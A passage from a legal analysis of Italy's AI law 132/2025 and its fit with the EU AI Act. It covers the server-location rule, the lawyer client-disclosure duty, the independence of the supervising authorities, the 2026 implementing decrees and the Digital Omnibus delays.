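The Senate softened this preference but also added a much stricter rule, which requires public-sector AI to run on servers in Italy. The government's original bill had no such requirement. The rule appears in Article 6 of the text the Senate sent to the Chamber (Camera dei Deputati, 2025), with an exception for systems used in military operations abroad. On 11 March the committees had set aside amendment 6.7 to that article, and the budget committee had suspended its opinion on amendment 6.6, but the minutes do not show whether the rule came from either amendment.

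The server rule was mandatory however sensitive the data were, so a town library's chatbot would have needed an Italian server, as would a system handling police records. The Commission had not seen the rule when it wrote its opinion. If the rule was a technical regulation, like the milder data-centre clause, Italy risked having to notify the bill again.

The government addressed the rule in the Chamber with amendment 6.15, and the deputies removed the obligation before their vote on 25 June 2025. The optional preference in Article 5 remained. The Democratic Party (Partito Democratico) voted against the bill. Its dossier *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), dated the same day as the vote, listed the security of sensitive data among the things the bill lacked.

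## Whether the enacted law still overlaps with the AI Act

Burelli thought the parts of the bill she had examined would be redundant even if Parliament removed every conflict with the AI Act. In July 2025, Agrati was still asking what purpose a national law served. The text did not change after that, so Agrati's analysis also applies to the enacted law.

Agrati's main objection was to the chapter of sector rules, which regulates AI in hospitals, workplaces, public offices and courts whatever the risk, although the AI Act applies across all sectors. She was not surprised that Parliament kept the chapter, since these rules were the reason for having a bill. She also warned that the law might be out of date from the start, because the Commission still had to supply much of the detail that the AI Act needs. She doubted that the law was an implementing measure, because it gave few technical or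 operational instructions and largely restated principles from the Act. That description fits Article 3, which lists principles such as transparency, proportionality and non-discrimination, but it does not fit the criminal provisions or the investment fund.

Practising lawyers disagree. Cleary Gottlieb warned that the law imposes obligations with immediate effect, that some of its provisions are unclear in how they apply, and that its compatibility with EU law is in doubt. Industry, by contrast, welcomed Article 3(5), which promises no obligations beyond those in the AI Act. Other lawyers think Italy is filling gaps in areas that the Act leaves to member states. *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*, Studio Cataldi's commentary on the first implementing decree, takes this view of the institutions, arguing that the Act supplies the substantive rules and Italy has to build the system of authorities,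 inspections and penalties. That is clearly right, but it leaves open whether Italy may also regulate how a doctor or a lawyer uses AI.

### Room for national rules on use

Whether a national rule overlaps with the AI Act depends on what the rule regulates, according to *I confini del diritto dell'Unione nella regolazione dell'IA* by Baldini, a doctoral researcher in Florence and Maastricht. Baldini thinks the Act fully harmonises the sale and first supply of every AI system, including those on which it places no duties. Italy could not, for instance, require an extra certificate for a spam filter unless the Commission approved an exception under the EU treaties. The Act also harmonises transparency for the systems listed in Article 50, though states may impose further duties on those who deploy these systems. In other respects, Baldini thinks states may still regulate the use of AI, as long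 as they respect the free movement of goods and services.

The test for free movement comes from another case against Italy, C-110/05 (2009), about a ban on motorcycles towing trailers. The Court of Justice treated the ban as an obstacle to trade, because people have little reason to buy a trailer they may not use, but accepted it on grounds of road safety. A state that restricts the use of AI would likewise have to show that it has a legitimate aim and that no milder measure would achieve it.

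Baldini expects the Court to apply this test strictly. The AI Act rests mainly on the treaty article on the internal market, and only a few provisions, such as those on biometric identification by the police, rest on the article on data protection. The Court tends to interpret legislation in light of its legal basis. Baldini grants that the Court might even decide the Act harmonises use completely, because Article 1 mentions use alongside sale. He is uneasy about the consequences because the Act imposes hardly any duties on systems that set personalised prices or recommend content, yet prevents states from regulating their sale.

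This leaves Italy more room to legislate than Burelli's argument that the Act bars national rules in sectors it does not address. The first recital supports Burelli because it also refers to restrictions on use. But a recital cannot create a prohibition that the articles lack, and Baldini's distinction between selling a system and using it better explains why the Act regulates some uses in detail and others not at all.

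### A contract drafted with AI

Suppose a lawyer in Turin asks an AI tool to draft a supply contract, corrects the draft and sends it to the client. The tool is not high-risk under the AI Act, because in the field of justice that category covers tools for judges and arbitrators.

The AI Act does not require the lawyer to tell the client about the tool. Article 50 requires the tool's provider to mark generated text, unless the tool only helps with standard editing. As a deployer, the lawyer would have to disclose the generated text only if she published it to inform the public, so this duty does not cover a private contract.

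Article 13(2) of the Italian law requires professionals, including lawyers, to inform clients about the AI systems they use, in "clear, simple and exhaustive" language, to protect the relationship of trust. The duty covers AI systems of every risk level, and the AI Act has no equivalent. Its relationship to Article 3(5) can be read in three ways.

On the most literal reading, Article 3(5) cancels the duty, because the law "does not produce new obligations" and this is a new obligation. But then Parliament would have written a rule and annulled it in the same law. Courts normally avoid interpretations that leave a provision without effect, and they prefer a specific rule to a general one of equal rank. The literal reading could also cancel the patient's right to know that AI is in use.

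Alternatively, Article 3(5) may not affect the duty. It concerns obligations "for AI systems", which could mean requirements for the systems themselves, such as documentation or human oversight. A lawyer's duties to a client would then fall under the law of the professions. This reading fits the stated purpose of Article 13(2), but it would make Article 3(5) much less useful to businesses, because Italy could add any number of duties as long as it addressed them to users.

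Article 3(5) is probably best read as limiting the Article 13 duty without removing it. Under Article 1(2), courts must interpret the whole law in line with the AI Act. The lawyer would have to say which tool she used and for what, but the word "exhaustive" would not require her to explain how the model works. She would need technical information from the provider to explain that, so Italy would in effect be adding to the provider's duties under the AI Act. No Italian court is known to have ruled on the point. Article 13 sets no penalty, so any sanction would have to come from contract law or professional discipline.

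The Italian law's own wording cannot establish that the duty is compatible with EU law. Article 50(6) of the AI Act preserves other national transparency obligations for "deployers of AI systems", a phrase that seems to cover the lawyer. Baldini thinks it covers only deployers of the systems listed in Article 50, and that Italy therefore cannot rely on it for a duty that extends to all AI systems. On that reading, Article 13(2) of the Italian law would have to pass the free-movement test, and he doubts that the duty is necessary to protect fundamental rights.

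Both parts of his argument are open to challenge. The wording of Article 50(6) is not limited to the listed systems, and a tool that generates contract text is on the list anyway, because its provider must mark the output. On free movement, the Court accepted in *Cipolla* (2006), a case about Italian lawyers' fees, that protecting clients and the proper administration of justice can justify a restriction. Adding a sentence to an engagement letter is a light burden by comparison. The duty could well be lawful, but as an addition that the AI Act permits rather than as part of the Act.

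Baldini is less worried about Article 13(1), which limits AI to support tasks and requires the professional's own intellectual work to prevail. He considers it compatible with the AI Act in principle because it is not a transparency rule, though it too must pass the free-movement test. It could still affect the market for AI tools more than the duty to inform clients does. If the tool writes nearly the whole contract and the lawyer changes only two clauses, she may have broken Article 13(1) even if she tells the client everything.

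### What the main provisions do

The table sorts the main provisions by their relation to EU law. Several combine new and existing rules, so the last column gives the main effect.

| Provision | Content | Relation to existing law | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20, authorities | Names AgID, ACN and the financial regulators | The AI Act requires states to designate authorities | Fills a gap |
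| Article 26, deepfakes | Makes it a crime to spread harmful, deceptive AI fakes without consent | The AI Act requires disclosure but creates no crimes | Fills a gap |
| Article 25, authorship | Protects works made with AI if they result from the author's intellectual work | The AI Act does not decide who counts as an author | Fills a gap |
| Article 25, data mining | Allows AI to extract text and data under existing copyright exceptions | The exceptions come from an EU directive of 2019 | Repeats |
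| Article 11, workplace information | Employers must tell workers about AI in cases already defined in a 1997 decree | Repeats Italian law; the AI Act has its own duty for high-risk systems | Repeats |
| Article 4(4), minors | Children under 14 need parental consent to access AI | The AI Act has no such rule | Adds |
| Article 13(2), clients | Professionals must tell clients about the AI they use | The AI Act has no general duty of this kind | Adds |

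The provision on minors' consent is the hardest to reconcile with Article 3(5). Its second half, on children's data, uses the age limit Italy had already chosen under the GDPR. But the first half covers access to any AI technology, from a chatbot to a video game with computer-controlled opponents, and the text in the Gazzetta Ufficiale does not specify who must check a child's age. If companies must do it, they may have to build an age check for the Italian market, which comes close to a condition for selling the product. If the rule only confirms that parents decide, it has little to do with the AI Act. Article 3(5) favours the second interpretation, though it would give children little protection.

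The workplace rule adds less than it appears to. The 1997 decree, as later amended, already required employers to disclose fully automated systems that make decisions about workers or monitor them. Even if an Italian court interpreted the new rule more broadly, Article 2(11) of the AI Act would allow that broader rule as more favourable to workers.

The deepfake offence works well alongside the AI Act. A person commits it only by causing unjust harm with content that could mislead others into thinking it is real, and prosecutors usually need a complaint from the victim. Someone who clearly labels a fake video, as Article 50 of the AI Act requires, is less likely to deceive anyone and therefore less likely to commit the Italian offence. The copyright provisions fit less neatly with the AI Act, because Article 26 of the Italian law also makes it a crime to extract text or data in breach of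 the existing exceptions. The AI Act leaves such penalties to other laws.

### The dispute over AgID and ACN

Italy's choice of authorities still has to satisfy the AI Act. On 16 April 2025, when the Chamber's committees began examining the bill, Ascani objected that AgID and ACN are government agencies, while the Act calls for independent authorities. Butti answered that the Act gives states discretion and that no EU country had created a dedicated independent authority.

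Butti was largely right about the general rule. Article 70 of the AI Act requires authorities to exercise their powers independently, impartially and without bias, but lets each state organise them as it needs. A government agency can therefore supervise AI if its decisions are free from political direction. The GDPR is stricter, requiring "complete independence" of data protection authorities.

Ascani still had reason to worry about that condition. The prime minister appoints and can dismiss the head of ACN, and Butti himself exercises the prime minister's functions over AgID. Article 20 makes AgID responsible for both promoting AI and overseeing the bodies that certify it, and gives ACN a similar double role in cybersecurity. This doesn't prove that the agencies will be biased, but an agency responsible for promoting AI may be reluctant to obstruct it.

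Butti's answer also left out an exception. Article 74(8) of the Act requires a data protection authority, or a body with equivalent guarantees, to supervise high-risk systems used in law enforcement, border control, justice and elections. Law 132/2025 preserved the existing powers of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, but did not give it this role. On this point, the law was not fully aligned with the Act in September 2025, when Butti said it was. The government corrected the omission in October 2026 with an implementing decree that, as Studio Cataldi explains, gives the Garante supervision in the fields covered by Article 74(8), including biometrics and justice.

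Butti's comparison with other countries is accurate only if he means bodies that are both new and independent. Spain created a dedicated AI supervision agency, AESIA, in 2023, but attached it to a ministry, which supports his point that the Act does not require a new independent body. But states could also use an existing independent regulator, as Italy eventually did with the Garante.

### The implementing decrees

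On 10 June 2026 the cabinet gave preliminary approval to two draft decrees under the legislative delegation. Consiglio dei Ministri (2026) described the resulting national framework as "fully consistent" with the AI Act. Briotti (2026) reported in *Approvato decreto sull'Intelligenza artificiale* that Alfredo Mantovano, another undersecretary in Meloni's office, said the decrees came from constant dialogue with the EU.

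The first draft decree, on the authorities' powers and AI training, went to Parliament on 3 July (Senato della Repubblica, 2026). The Garante's opinion of 29 July lists the parts of Article 24 that the draft used, including inspections, penalties and courses for professionals (Garante Privacy, 2026). The government adopted the decree as Legislative Decree 179/2026 on 7 October, three days before the twelve-month deadline, and it took effect on 23 October.

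The decree also does much more than name inspectors. It has 54 articles, almost twice as many as the law itself, and covers subjects including schools, the professions and safety at work, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of an article in the business daily Il Sole 24 Ore. Studio Cataldi adds that the decree extends trade-secret protection to components used in training algorithms. The financial news site Coinlabs' *Intelligenza artificiale al lavoro* (2026) reports that employers must now assess the risks of AI at work and train their staff on them.

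Article 3(5) does not rule out such duties, because it covers only obligations that "this law" creates, and the decree is a separate act of equal rank. Businesses that took the clause as a general promise against extra rules read too much into it. The AI Act probably allows the new workplace duties under its exception for workers, but they still add to the Act's requirements.

The second draft concerns police use of AI and civil and criminal liability. Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026) shows that the government sent it to Parliament on 24 June 2026. Its final adoption is unconfirmed. If the government missed the October deadline, the liability rules may need a new delegation. Article 24 extends the deadline for these rules only if Parliament's sixty days for comment end within the thirty days before the deadline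 or after it. Counted from 24 June, the sixty days ended on 23 August, too early to trigger an extension.

These subjects leave more room for national law. The AI Act lets each state decide, within limits, whether its police may use real-time facial recognition in public places, and the Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025. Neither draft invoked Article 16, which separately empowers the government to regulate the data and algorithms used for training. In areas the AI Act covers, Article 16 bars obligations beyond those in the Act. This limit is clearer than the one in Article 3(5) because it binds the decrees directly.

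Mantovano referred to dialogue with the EU, but this does not establish that Italy notified the drafts under the TRIS procedure, and there is no known Commission objection to them. Italy may not have needed to notify them, because a decree that only gives authorities powers or sets fines under the AI Act is not a technical regulation, though individual clauses could be. No infringement case is confirmed either. Agrati thought in July 2025 that the risk of one remained, and Baldini, writing about the enacted law, still treated a challenge before the Court of Justice as a future possibility.

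### The Digital Omnibus

The EU has meanwhile changed the AI Act, which Italy was trying to align its law with. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital legislation, postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Ecoseven, *AI Act e Digital Omnibus*, 2026), and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (BitMAT, *AI Act*). The transparency duties for chatbots and AI-generated content still started in August 2026 (Fabi, *AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii*, 2026).

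The provisions of Law 132/2025 that refer to the AI Act needed no rewriting. Article 2 takes its definitions from the Act, and the law does not copy the Act's timetable for high-risk systems. On this point, Agrati's fear that the law would soon be out of date has not come true.

But the delay makes some Italian additions more noticeable. Since October 2026, Italian law has required companies that use AI to screen job applicants to assess workplace risks and train staff. The Act's high-risk rules for the same software will not apply for another year. Under the original timetable, the two sets of duties would have started within three months of each other.

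The delay also extends the justice ministry's temporary power to authorise AI in the ordinary courts, which lasts until the AI Act is fully implemented. The ministry will now keep that power until at least December 2027, when the high-risk rules for judicial AI begin to apply. If "fully implemented" includes the rules for AI in products, which have little to do with courts, the power will last until August 2028.
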